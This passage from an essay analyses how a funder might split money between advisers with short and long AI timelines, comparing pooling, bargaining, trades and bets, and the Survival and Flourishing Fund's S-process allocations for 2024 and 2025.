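| Nash solution; funder repeats an old $20 million split if talks fail | $20 million | 33% | 33% | 2.5% |
| Long camp controls everything | $1 million | 10% | 0% | 16% |

So the real dispute is over who sets the weights. A funder that pools credences chooses λ directly, ideally as its own probability that the short camp is right. In a bargain, λ comes out of the negotiation. At the Nash solution, a camp's matching weight is proportional to its bargaining weight divided by its gain over the fallback. This follows from the formula, because a small change in the budget changes the logarithm of the Nash product by

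w_S × ΔV_S / (V_S − d_S) + w_L × ΔV_L / (V_L − d_L),

and at the maximum this is zero. If the fallback is no spending, the short camp gains 6.77 and the long camp 7.43, so the short camp's weight is 7.43 / (6.77 + 7.43), or 52%.

That 52% would change if the funder changed the fallback, even if nobody learned anything about AI, because it isn't anybody's estimate of which camp is right. An adviser who dislikes the bargain's result can fairly ask what evidence supports that weight, and the answer is that the weight was never meant to be based on evidence. But the 50% in a linear pool often has little evidence behind it either.

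### Equal money can mean very unequal weight

Separate budgets stay close to the pool in the running example because the camps are on opposite sides of 50%. Suppose instead that the short camp says 40% and the long camp still says 10%. The short camp wants $31 million of the $100 million to go to the fast programme, so it spends that much of its own $50 million there and the rest on the slow programme. The long camp wants only $1 million in the fast programme, so it adds nothing. The result is what the short camp would have chosen with the whole $100 million, so the short camp's matching weight is 100%.

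A linear pool with equal weights would give a probability of 25% and put $10 million into the fast programme. The Nash solution, with no spending as the fallback, would put $12 million there. If 25% is the right probability, separate budgets lose about 3.5% of the attainable value.

When both camps want most of the money to go to the same programme, equal budgets let the less certain camp decide the final split. The camps may often agree in this way, since many informed people put the chance of transformative AI within five years below one half. Before adopting separate budgets because they seem neutral, a funder should work out which pooling weights would produce the same spending.

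### Bargains that match no pool

Some procedures that resemble bargaining, such as giving each camp its own budget, can leave both camps worse off than they need to be. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a programme does the same amount of good, and the funder adds a steady programme that does 0.6 units of good per million dollars no matter when AI arrives. The fast programme does 1 unit per million only if AI comes early, and the slow programme does 1 unit per million only if it comes late. With separate budgets, the short camp spends its $50 million on the fast programme, where it expects 0.8 units per million, and the long camp spends its $50 million on the slow programme, where it expects 0.9. Each camp expects the combined spending to do 50 units of good, but would expect 60 if the full $100 million went to the steady programme.

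No weights can justify the separate budgets here. A funder with a pooled forecast of 45% would put all the money into the steady programme, and the camps would agree to do the same if they negotiated with separate budgets as the fallback. Separate budgets are therefore a reasonable starting point for talks, but a poor outcome when both camps quite like the same programme.

Pooling can also produce the same spending as some trades, without any negotiation. In the earlier example with two grant rounds, the camps did best when the long camp gave way in the first round and the short camp in the second. Any pooled probability between 30% and 70% leads to the same spending, because the fast programme then looks better than the steady one in the first round, and the slow programme looks better in the second.

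A funder can run into the same trouble by using different weights for different grants. Suppose it has $100 million each for nuclear and biological risk, both with the square-root returns of the running example. The nuclear team repeats an old split and gives its fast programme $20 million, while the biology team divides its money evenly. The short camp values the two budgets together at 12.44 and the long camp at 15.57. If each team had given its fast programme $34 million, the values would have been 12.58 and 15.79. Both camps lose a little over 1% because the two splits imply different weights on the short camp, 33% for the nuclear budget and 57% for the biological one. The funder can avoid this by using one set of weights everywhere, whether it gets them from evidence or from a single negotiation over the whole budget.

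### How much the choice matters depends on returns

If 45% is the right probability, equal budgets lose only 0.5% of the attainable value under square-root returns. That difference is much too small to argue over, given how uncertain the 45% is.

The loss from equal budgets grows as returns diminish more slowly. If value rises with spending to the power 0.9 instead of 0.5, the pool's share for the fast programme falls from $40 million to $12 million, and equal budgets lose about 4%. Under constant returns, the pool puts all $100 million into the slow programme, for an expected value of 55. Equal budgets have an expected value of 50, a loss of about 9%.

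With constant returns, the equivalence still holds but doesn't help the funder choose a budget. Every split of the $100 million is Pareto-optimal, and every split except the two extremes is optimal only at a pooled probability of 50%, where all splits are equally good. At any other pooled probability, the best split gives all the money to one option.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a philanthropist, James, who can't decide how much animal suffering counts compared with human poverty. Many people in his position want to split their money between the two causes. Maximising expected value supports a split if returns diminish, but with constant returns it supports one only if the two causes have equal expected value. Bargaining supports a split either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt come to think that expected value handles the case better, and that the urge to split probably either reflects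 diminishing returns or is mistaken.

Splitting the budget evenly has some merit when the probability itself is uncertain. Under constant returns, a funder that puts everything into the slow programme because it gives short timelines a 45% chance loses 18% of the achievable expected value if the right figure is 55%. An even split loses 9% whichever figure is right. It never does very well, but it avoids giving the whole budget to the wrong programme because of a small error in the weights. A pure expected-value maximiser would reply that the funder should average over its doubts about the probability and act on the result. That is correct, but it assumes the average is better than a guess.

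Returns diminish as total spending in a field grows, so a small funder may face nearly constant returns. Suppose other donors already spend $500 million on each programme, and each programme's value is the square root of its total spending. A funder with $100 million and a probability of 45% should then put everything into the slow programme, because even the last dollar does more good there than it would in the fast one. An even split loses 7% of the good the funder's money could do. The choice of method therefore matters more to a funder that adds a little to two crowded fields than to one that pays for most of both. To find out which position it is in, a funder can ask the people running each programme what the first and last $10 million of a grant would buy.

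### When the logarithmic pool overrules both camps

With two possible outcomes, any probability between the camps' 10% and 80%, including the logarithmic pool's 40%, is a linear pool with some choice of weights. This is no longer true with three outcomes, as in the earlier example of camps that divide the future into early, middle and late periods. One camp's credences are 80%, 19% and 1%, and the other's are 1%, 19% and 80%.

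The funder has to choose between a project that pays 1 unit if AI arrives in the middle period and nothing otherwise, and a project that pays 0.3 units for certain. Both camps value the first at 0.19 units and the second at 0.3, so both prefer the second. The logarithmic pool gives the middle period a probability of about 52%, so a funder that uses it will choose the first project even though every adviser prefers the second.

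The effect on a whole budget can be large. Suppose the funder has $100 million to divide among three programmes, one for each period, with square-root returns. The logarithmic pool puts $69 million into the middle programme and about $15 million into each of the others. The linear pool puts $10 million into the middle programme and $45 million into each of the others. Each camp values the logarithmic pool's budget at 4.76 and the linear pool's at 6.03.

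A linear pool can never do this. Its expected value for a project is a weighted average of the camps' expected values, so if every camp prefers one project, the pool does too. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in a survey of social choice under uncertainty, explain that the converse also holds. If everyone shares the same values, a group that respects unanimous preferences and maximises expected value must use a linear pool. In the example, every linear pool gives the middle period a probability of 19%. A funder that gives it any other probability will disagree with both camps about some pair of projects. *Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (2022) extends the result to groups that respect unanimity only approximately, showing that their pools must be approximately linear.

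A version of this holds for advisers who give ranges instead of single numbers. According to *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), if a group respects unanimous choices where its members' values agree, it can use only linear pools of probabilities that its members find plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers a complementary principle, that the group may not discard any combination of its members' plausible probabilities. Suppose the short camp says 70–90% and the long camp 5–15%. With equal weights, the combinations run from 37.5% to 52.5%, which would justify spending between $26 million and $55 million on the fast programme. Every method in the table that treats the camps equally, and doesn't just repeat an old split, gives an amount in that range. If advisers are this unsure of their own credences, the funder could pick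 whichever of those methods is easiest to run.

But unanimity can mislead when advisers know different things. The two advisers described earlier had each ruled out a different period, so their combined evidence left only the middle one. In a similar example from Mongin and Pivato, two people start out thinking the middle state is only 2% likely, and each then rules out a different one of the other two states. Each still prefers a project that pays 100 in either of those other states to one that pays 100 in the middle state, because the expected payoffs are 96 and 4. Linear pooling leads to the same mistaken choice, while logarithmic pooling leads to the project that pays in the middle state.

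The funder can deal with this by getting the advisers to share their evidence before they compare projects. If both camps still prefer the certain 0.3 after hearing everything the other has to say, the funder has little reason to overrule them. It might still do so if it doubts the advisers in general. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a decision-maker who trusts a panel of experts less, and takes a safer option, because they reach the same valuation from very different beliefs. That seems a fair response to bad advisers, but it doesn't favour the logarithmic pool, which picks the riskier project here.

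The best argument for the logarithmic pool is still that it handles news consistently. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) proves that, under mild conditions, a group whose preferences depend only on its members' current preferences can update by Bayes' rule only if it averages beliefs geometrically and values linearly. Letting the weights in a linear pool vary with current credences doesn't avoid this result. Updating the weights by each camp's past predictions does, because the funder's choices then no longer depend on current preferences alone. Doing this for every report would be tedious, but a funder that doesn't do it has to choose between inconsistent updating and sometimes overruling everyone.

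### What changes when the camps want different things

So far, both camps have put the same value on every outcome. Now suppose they don't. Perhaps the short camp cares mostly about people alive today, while the long camp cares mostly about future generations. Write u_S and u_L for the camps' values. If the funder adds the camps' expected values with equal weights, an outcome counts in proportion to

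- 0.8u_S + 0.1u_L if AI comes early, and
- 0.2u_S + 0.9u_L if AI comes late.

The short camp's values count eight times as much as the long camp's in the early case, but the long camp's count four and a half times as much as the short camp's in the late case. No fixed set of values can match both weightings, so the funder's plan, though still Pareto-optimal, no longer maximises expected value under any pooled probability. The two exceptions are when the camps have the same values or the same credences.

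Mongin and Pivato use this reasoning to sketch a proof of a theorem by Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. Suppose two people and the group they belong to all maximise expected value, and the two people agree about at least one choice. Suppose also that the group must prefer an option whenever both people do, or when one does and the other is indifferent. If the two people have different values, the group can meet these conditions only if they assign identical probabilities. If the group has to follow only weaker kinds of unanimity, solutions exist, but they are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences decide everything.

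Two earlier results support the same conclusion. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, considered procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from their values. If such a procedure keeps any belief that everyone shares and always leads to Pareto-optimal decisions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989) showed that when two people differ in both probabilities and values, the only expected-value preferences that respect all the strict preferences they share are each person's own.

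Dietrich illustrates the problem with a numerical example of a duel. Two gentlemen each believe they have an 85% chance of winning. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, so he values the duel at 0.85 − 0.75, or 0.10. The second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, so he values it at 0.85. Both value not fighting at 0, so both want to fight. If the group averages their beliefs and values separately, each man has a 50% chance of winning. A win for the first is worth 0.5 on average, and a win for the second is worth −2, so the duel is worth −0.75 and the group calls it off. Averaging the beliefs geometrically gives almost the same answer.

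Most people would be glad that it did. Mongin (2017) calls such agreement "spurious unanimity", because it depends on the two disagreements cancelling out, and thinks a group needn't respect it. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows that a group can average both beliefs and values linearly if it has to respect unanimity only when its members share the relevant beliefs.

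Other ways around the impossibility are more limited than they look. Mongin and Pivato report that it survives even if people don't maximise expected value, so long as they prefer any option that is better whatever happens. It also doesn't help much if camps admit to being unsure of their probabilities. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, studies people who find some probabilities more plausible than others and who may leave some options unranked. If each person cares about something the others don't, a group that respects unanimity has to ignore someone unless they all share a most plausible probability, and having similar ones isn't enough.

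A funder whose camps differ in values therefore can't count on bargaining and pooling to agree. It can bargain and respect every shared preference, including ones like the gentlemen's, or it can average beliefs and values separately and sometimes overrule a preference both camps share. The choice of method can change the allocation a lot. In *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, Davis (2025) used Rethink Priorities' moral parliament tool to divide money between global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. When he kept the credences in the ethical theories fixed and changed only the method for combining them, any one of the three causes could get at least 75% of the money, and in some cases nearly all of it.

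### Is it really about timelines?

A funder can't tell from a budget request alone whether an adviser disagrees about dates or about values. An adviser who wants $94 million for the fast programme might put early arrival at 80% and value success equally whether AI arrives early or late. She might instead put early arrival at 50% and value early success four times as much, or put it at 10% and value early success 36 times as much. All three views give the early case four times the weight of the late one, so the square-root formula gives the same budget.

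Mongin and Pivato explain that, in general, you can infer a unique set of probabilities from someone's choices only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which state of the world occurs. Their example is a greenhouse effect so extreme that it nearly destroys life on earth, after which nobody would care much about how income was distributed. Transformative AI could easily change the value of outcomes that much.

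So the funder should ask each adviser for two numbers, a credence p in early arrival and a preferred budget x for the fast programme. The relative importance she gives to early success is then

k = ((1 − p) / p) × √(x / (100 − x)).

If k is about 1 for both camps, the dispute is probably about timelines. If an adviser says 60% but wants only $36 million for the fast programme, her k is 0.5, so she values late success twice as much as early success.

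An adviser might adjust her stated credence to fit the budget she wants, perhaps without noticing. So the funder could also ask how much she would spend if she knew that the chance was 45%. Advisers who differ only about timelines should all answer $40 million. If one answers $73 million, her k is 2, whatever she believes about AI. The funder could also compare credences and requests before and after major news. If a new METR report brings two advisers' credences together but their requests stay as far apart as before, their disagreement over the budget comes from something other than timelines.

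The adviser's k may differ from 1 because of her factual beliefs rather than her values. She may agree with Ord that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, or she may expect returns to diminish more slowly than the square root does. The other camp can check these claims. To separate them from values, the funder can ask what each programme would achieve, such as how many deaths it would prevent, and then ask the adviser to compare those results as if they were certain. For example, the funder could ask whether preventing a pandemic in 2045 is as good as preventing an equally deadly one in 2028, or whether a 1% lower chance of extinction is better than saving 100 million people alive today.

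The question about dates matters most for timeline camps, because an adviser who discounts later benefits will favour fast work just as she would if she expected AI sooner. If she counts anything after five years at half its value, her k is 2. Mongin and Pivato mention that Jackson and Yariv proved a version of the impossibility theorem in which people differ over discount rates instead of probabilities. Neither more research on AI progress nor a better way of pooling forecasts will settle a disagreement over discount rates.

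## Should the camps trade on their different beliefs?

The camps disagree about how likely the funder is to need money in five years, and a fixed split of the budget doesn't take advantage of that. Suppose the funder sets money aside to spend in five years if transformative AI hasn't arrived. The short camp thinks there is a 20% chance that this money will do any good, so it values control of each dollar at 20 cents today. The long camp values it at 90 cents. If the long camp buys control from the short camp at any price between 20 and 90 cents, each camp is better off by its own estimate. At 50 cents, the short camp gains 30 cents per dollar and the long camp gains 40.

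These figures assume that money earns no interest, that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, and that money is useless once AI has arrived. Interest lowers the prices, but both camps could still gain from a trade. If both could earn 5% a year by investing, a guaranteed dollar in five years would be worth 78 cents today, and the acceptable prices would range from 16 to 71 cents.

### A deal over two budgets

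To see how much good such a trade could do, suppose the funder has $100 million now and will get another $100 million in five years, which will be useful only if AI hasn't arrived by then. The first budget works as in the running example. The second pays for a new fast programme, which helps only if AI arrives in years six to ten, and a new slow programme, which helps only if AI arrives after year ten. Returns follow the same square-root rule as before. If the first five years pass without AI, the short camp will again put the chance of AI arriving in the next five at 80%, and the long camp will again put it at 10%.

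With separate, equal budgets, each camp spends $50 million on its favourite programme in each round. Suppose the short camp instead buys $15 million of the other camp's first-round budget with $30 million of its own second-round budget, a price of 50 cents per later dollar.

| | Equal budgets in both rounds | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast programme now | $50 million | $65 million |
| Slow programme now | $50 million | $35 million |
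| Fast programme in year five, if AI hasn't arrived | $50 million | $20 million |
| Slow programme in year five, if AI hasn't arrived | $50 million | $80 million |
| Value to the short camp | 8.49 | 8.71 |
| Value to the long camp | 13.44 | 13.78 |

Each camp expects the trade to make the money do about 2.6% more good, so equal budgets, which were Pareto-optimal with only one round, no longer are. The short camp spends more of its money while it thinks there is still time, and the long camp gets most of the later budget, which it is fairly sure the funder will need.

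The gain looks much bigger if each camp counts only the money it controls. The short camp gets $15 million for something it values at $6 million, and the long camp pays $15 million for something it values at $27 million. Together they would think they had gained $21 million, even though the funder has no more money than before.

### Why the weights should follow the predictions

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that when two parties with different beliefs will learn something before they finish acting, every Pareto-optimal plan must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what was observed. Critch had in mind two people or countries that jointly own a machine, but the result applies equally to a funder carrying out a plan for two camps.

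The proof is short. As the previous section explained, a Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of the camps' expected values. Let o be what the funder learns before it spends the second budget. Each possible o contributes this much to the sum:

w_S × P_S(o) × E_S[V | o] + w_L × P_L(o) × E_L[V | o].

Here P_S(o) is the probability the short camp gave to o, and E_S[V | o] is the value it expects once o has happened. The long camp's terms are defined the same way. Because the funder can choose a different budget for each o, the best plan maximizes each of these contributions separately. Under that plan, when o happens, the funder gives the short camp a weight of w_S × P_S(o) and the long camp a weight of w_L × P_L(o).

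If the camps start with equal weights and five years pass without transformative AI, the ratio of their new weights is 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.9, or 2 to 9. The new weights are therefore about 18% and 82%.

Bayes' rule gives a linear pool the same weights, because it also multiplies each camp's weight by the probability that camp gave to what happened. With weights of 18% and 82%, the camps' forecasts of 80% and 10% for the next five years average to about 23%. The funder would put $8 million of the second budget into the fast programme, compared with $40 million if it had kept using 45%.

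The deal in the table is nearly a plan of this kind. It gives the fast programme $65 million now, which matches a starting weight of 68% on the short camp. Five years without AI would reduce that weight to 32%, and under such a plan the fast programme would then get about $19 million in the second round, close to the $20 million in the deal.

The short camp has a reasonable complaint if the funder starts from equal budgets and simply announces that it will update the shares. If AI does not arrive, the short camp's share falls to 18%. If AI does arrive, the camp is proved right but has no useful second budget to control. It values equal shares now and an 18% share later at 8.12, less than the 8.49 it expects from equal shares in both rounds. So it should ask for more money now in exchange for the smaller share later, and the long camp can afford to give it more.

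Critch's result implies that a party that predicts well gains influence for its values as well as its forecasts when the camps also want different things. If the short camp cared mostly about people alive today, five years without AI would make the funder care less about those people, even though AI's arrival date has no bearing on how much they matter. Critch accepts that this is counterintuitive, but parties who refuse to let their weights move in this way are turning down deals that both want.

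His theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and does not want to revise its own view further. A camp with evidence that the other lacks should share it before they trade.

### Can both camps really gain?

The obvious objection to trading is that the camps can't both be right. Critch's own example shows why this is worrying. A robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 27 instead of 20. But whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, when they could have had 20 each.

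Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that an outsider needn't respect agreement like this, or like that of the two duellists. In his view, a preference isn't a reason in itself, so an outsider has to look at why people hold their preferences, and if their reasons conflict, their agreement doesn't settle what the outsider should do.

He imagines a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring in many goods and newcomers, and hope these will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life, but they expect too little traffic to threaten it and want the bridge for a bit more convenience. Everyone therefore wants the bridge, but the second group should oppose it if the first is right about the traffic, and the first group won't get the change it hopes for if the second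 is right.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a less demanding test. Everyone involved must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one set of probabilities that would make them all prefer it if they shared it. Suppose two people bet on the price of oil, one putting the chance of a high price at two-thirds and the other at one-third. Their bet fails the second part of the test because any probability that favours one side counts against the other. Now suppose an inventor who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success sells half the profits to an investor who gives it 30%. They disagree more than the oil traders, but their deal passes. If both believed 90%, the inventor would still want to sell to avoid the risk, and the investor, who doesn't mind the risk, would still want to buy.

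Alice and Bob's deal fails because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one-third.

Whether the deal between the timeline camps passes depends on what they care about. Suppose each cares only about the money it controls, and let q be the probability that AI doesn't arrive within five years. The short camp's expected gain is 15 − 30q million dollars, and the long camp's is 30q − 15 million. These always add up to zero, so no single q can make both positive. The deal is then a pure bet, and the $21 million gain isn't real.

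Now suppose the camps share the aim of reducing existential risk and count the good done by all the money, whoever spends it. They would then agree about any deal if they had the same credences. The short camp likes this deal at its own credences, so the long camp would like it too if it adopted them, and vice versa. Any deal that both camps accept therefore passes the test, as long as they really do value outcomes in the same way. It also passes a stricter version that Gilboa and colleagues mention, in which every party must gain under each party's beliefs.

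Here is what the deal does to the total good done, depending on when AI arrives:

| AI arrives | Short camp's credence | Long camp's credence | Effect of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within five years | 80% | 10% | +0.99 |
| In years six to ten | 16% | 9% | −3.75 |
| Later | 4% | 81% | +0.72 |

The short camp likes the deal mainly because it expects AI within five years, and the long camp likes it mainly because it expects AI after ten. Unlike in the bridge example, both camps should want the deal if either camp's forecast is right. That gives the funder a good reason to allow it without deciding whose forecast is better, though Mongin could still object that the camps have different reasons.

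Both camps could still be wrong. The deal is bad for anyone who puts the chance of arrival in years six to ten above about 21%, which is a reasonable view given that the short camp itself puts it at 16%. The risk is greatest if each camp has separate evidence against the other's favoured period, because the middle period may then be the most likely of the three. A funder should ask both camps about those years before approving the deal.

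Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the no-betting test. The shared probabilities don't have to be ones that anybody holds, so the parties can rescue a bad deal by adding a far-fetched possibility in which it makes everyone better off. A funder can prevent this by insisting on probabilities that one of its advisers believes. *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, a later paper by Gilboa and Samuelson, argues that the test might also be too strict for people who aren't Bayesian, which could include advisers who give a range of probabilities because they can't settle on one.

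Gilboa and colleagues think the case for restricting bets is strongest when institutions manage other people's money. A funder's advisers are usually spending donors' money, and the donors gain nothing when one group of advisers wins control of it from another. So the funder should judge a deal by the extra good it expects from the spending, and ignore how pleased each camp is with its share. This deal is worth an extra 0.28 under the equal-weight linear pool.

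### What happens when people bet on AI

People have already made bets with a similar structure, though for much less money. The economist Bryan Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that the optimist pays the pessimist in advance. Otherwise, the pessimist could never spend the winnings. Caplan gave $250 to Greg Colbourn, who fears that AI will soon kill everyone. If the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030, Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation.

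Colbourn had already made a larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who describes it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, he owes Grilo, or an organisation Grilo chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation. Grilo planned to direct the money to an animal welfare charity. The payment would be due in January 2028, so the bet is still open.

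This bet also changed when money was spent, which affects whether both sides could really gain. Colbourn said a given sum for PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than double that sum in 2028. If so, he would have wanted the deal even if he had shared Grilo's view that the risk of extinction was tiny, so the deal passes the no-betting test.

But Colbourn may not have needed a bet. As Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out, he could have borrowed €10,000, donated it and repaid perhaps €15,000 in four years. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, and that he wanted to show publicly how serious he was. Before a funder lets its camps trade, it should ask whether it could get the same result without a trade. If both camps think that money does more good now, the funder can spend some of its reserve early without a contract between them.

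A bet from August 2026 is closer to a bet on AI timelines, although its outcome depends on economic growth. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached at least a year earlier. Otherwise Moll's side wins. The bet is open until a quarter qualifies or the official figures for the last quarter of 2033 come out, probably in early 2034.

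At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. But it gets paid only after that growth has begun, when money may matter much less. The winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or existential risk, perhaps after the most dangerous period has passed. If a dollar is worth only half as much to MacAskill's side by then, it needs a 33% chance to break even. The odds people accept in such bets can therefore understate how likely they think rapid change is.

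The deal between the funder's camps avoids most of this problem because the short camp gets its extra money at the start. The contract still has to specify who controls the second budget if AI arrives, since the money might be useful even then.

### Who decides whether AI has arrived?

If transformative AI hadn't arrived by year five, the long camp would gain control of $30 million, so the short camp would have a motive to argue that it had arrived. By then, AI companies might have automated their own research while arms-control treaties and health ministries worked much as they do today. Under some thresholds that forecasters use, that would count as transformative AI, although the slow programme could still succeed.

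The bet on growth shows how much detail a clear rule can need. Its terms specify the official data series, exclude recoveries from recessions, and set which estimate to use if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%. They also define the population as humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. A neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will settle anything else. An earlier bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, relies on trust instead, because Caplan is both a party to the bet and the judge of whether Karnofsky's conditions have plausibly been met by the end of 2044.

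GDP would be a poor trigger for a funder because AI could transform weapons or laboratories well before economic growth reaches 15%. A better contract would define arrival by whether the slow programme could still do its job. It would also name an outside judge before any money changes hands, and a replacement in case the judge resigns or dies within five years.

### Will anyone keep the promise?

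The short camp gets its money now, while the long camp has to trust people who may not work for the funder yet to repay it later. In the two-budget example, the long camp gives up 0.94 units of expected good in the first round and expects to gain 1.28 in the second. It should refuse the deal if it thinks the funder is less than 73% likely to honour it.

Grilo made a similar calculation. He could have invested his €10,000 instead, so the bet was worthwhile only if he expected to receive at least 60% of the promised payment. He expected about 90%. Guaranteeing such payments is difficult. Colbourn considered using his house as security for other bets, but was told that the contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. The bet on growth has no escrow either and relies on the parties' reputations.

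A funder has an easier job because it controls both budgets and can put the second into a separate fund with written rules. It may also have little reason to break its promise. If it started with equal weights, then after five years without AI it would give the short camp about 18% of the weight anyway, close to the 20% of the budget that the camp would get under the deal.

The promise would be hardest to keep if AI hadn't arrived by year five but was plainly about to. The contract would then put $80 million into slow work that was likely to achieve nothing, and a sensible director would want to break it. Critch's rule avoids this problem because it uses everything the funder has observed, not just whether AI has arrived. If the other evidence by year five were 4.5 times as likely on the short camp's view as on the long camp's, it would cancel the 2-to-9 ratio and make the weights equal again.

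To apply that rule, the camps would have to give probabilities in advance for several years of benchmark results and METR reports, which would give them more to argue about. That is a lot of trouble for a gain of 2.6%. A simpler contract could move a smaller sum and cancel the later payment if the named judge thinks AI is likely to arrive within a few years. The long camp would ask for a better price because it would sometimes get nothing for the money it gave up.

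## What happened when a funder used delegation and averaging in the same round?

Almost all the budgets discussed so far have been hypothetical, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund has divided real money in a similar way. The fund advises Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, on which grants to make. Since 2024, it has let individual advisers direct most of the money and has allocated the rest using a computed average of their views.

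The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and calls its advisers recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes roughly these steps:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they evaluate, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding.
2. The recommenders vote on which applicants to discuss, argue about them, and revise their curves until the last meeting.
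3. The funder draws the same sort of curve for each recommender, showing how valuable it would be to let that person direct another dollar.
4. A program lets the recommenders take turns. On each turn, it gives a little of one recommender's money to whichever applicant that recommender now values most.
5. The funder looks at the resulting grants and can adjust them.

Whenever someone changes a curve, the funder can rerun the program to see what would happen if it trusted one recommender more and another less.

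### A small example

Suppose a funder has $2 million and two recommenders. Ann expects transformative AI early and Ben expects it late. A fast programme, a slow programme and a steady programme apply for money, and the recommenders value the first dollar given to each as follows.

| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Slow | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every curve is a straight line that falls to zero at $2 million. The funder trusts both recommenders equally, so each directs $1 million in steps of $10,000.

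Ann gives her whole $1 million to the fast programme. Once it has $990,000, she still values its next dollar at 5.05, slightly more than the steady programme's first dollar, so she gives it her last $10,000 too. Ben gives his whole $1 million to the slow programme in the same way, and the steady programme gets nothing. Using the average curves for the full $2 million would have given each applicant $667,000.

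Ann and Ben each value the delegated budget at 7.5, less than the 8.33 they give the averaged one. Separate budgets had the same weakness earlier, when both camps quite liked a steady programme but neither paid for it.

The funder's own curves determine how much each recommender can spend. Suppose its curves for Ann and Ben both start at 10 and fall by 5 for each million dollars that recommender directs. If the funder then trusts Ben more and starts his curve at 12, he gets $1.2 million and Ann gets $800,000. Ben now has enough to fund his second choice, the steady programme, which gets about $130,000 of his money. So the S-process favours each recommender's top choices most strongly when budgets are small.

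### Why one enthusiast can be enough

The fund says the S-process generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that excite everyone, and it warns readers not to treat the results as the group's average opinion.

The difference grows with the number of recommenders. If one of twelve values an applicant's first dollar at 10 and the others value it at 0, the average is 0.83, which is below that of an applicant all twelve value at 1. If the one who favors the applicant has her own budget, she can fund it anyway.

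She may well know something the others don't. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, writes that he spent far more than the required hours as a recommender in 2024 and 2025 and still had no time to investigate every promising application seriously. Some low valuations will therefore come from people who hardly looked at the application. Treating skipped applications as worthless when averaging would penalise projects for being small and obscure.

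On the other hand, the most enthusiastic of twelve people is more likely than the rest to have overestimated an applicant. The S-process gives the other eleven no veto, though they can argue with her and publicly disown the grant afterwards. In 2025 at least two recommenders disowned a $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio. Averaging didn't block the recommendation either, since $108,000 of the money came from the average.

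### Where the money went in 2025

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders worked in three tracks: a Main Track, a Freedom Track on AI and concentrations of power, and a Fairness Track on using AI to help the disempowered. The fund also created a simulated thirteenth recommender, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were the average of the twelve people's curves, scaled so that everyone had equal influence. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the same arrangement a year earlier.

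| Who directed the money | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $11.78 million | $14.97 million |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $3.29 million | $13.99 million |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2.26 million | $1.80 million |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69 million | $3.58 million |
| Total, after rounding | $19.01 million | $34.33 million |

The average determined where only about 9% of the money went in 2024 and 10% in 2025. Tallinn's choice of whom to trust mattered much more. In 2025 the Freedom Track directed about $4.7 million per recommender, the Main Track $2.5 million and the Fairness Track $0.6 million. The fund had expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million in total. The track names don't reliably show what the grants were for, because recommenders often funded work outside their own track. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11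 million.

The routes funded some organisations very differently. These are the 2025 recommendations for seven of them, in thousands of dollars:

| | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 1,530 | 361 | 0 | 144 | 2,035 |
| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 0 | 1,607 |
| SecureDNA | 1,423 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| PIBBSS | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| FAR AI | 63 | 10 | 170 | 676 | 919 |
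| Tarbell Center | 286 | 47 | 48 | 402 | 783 |
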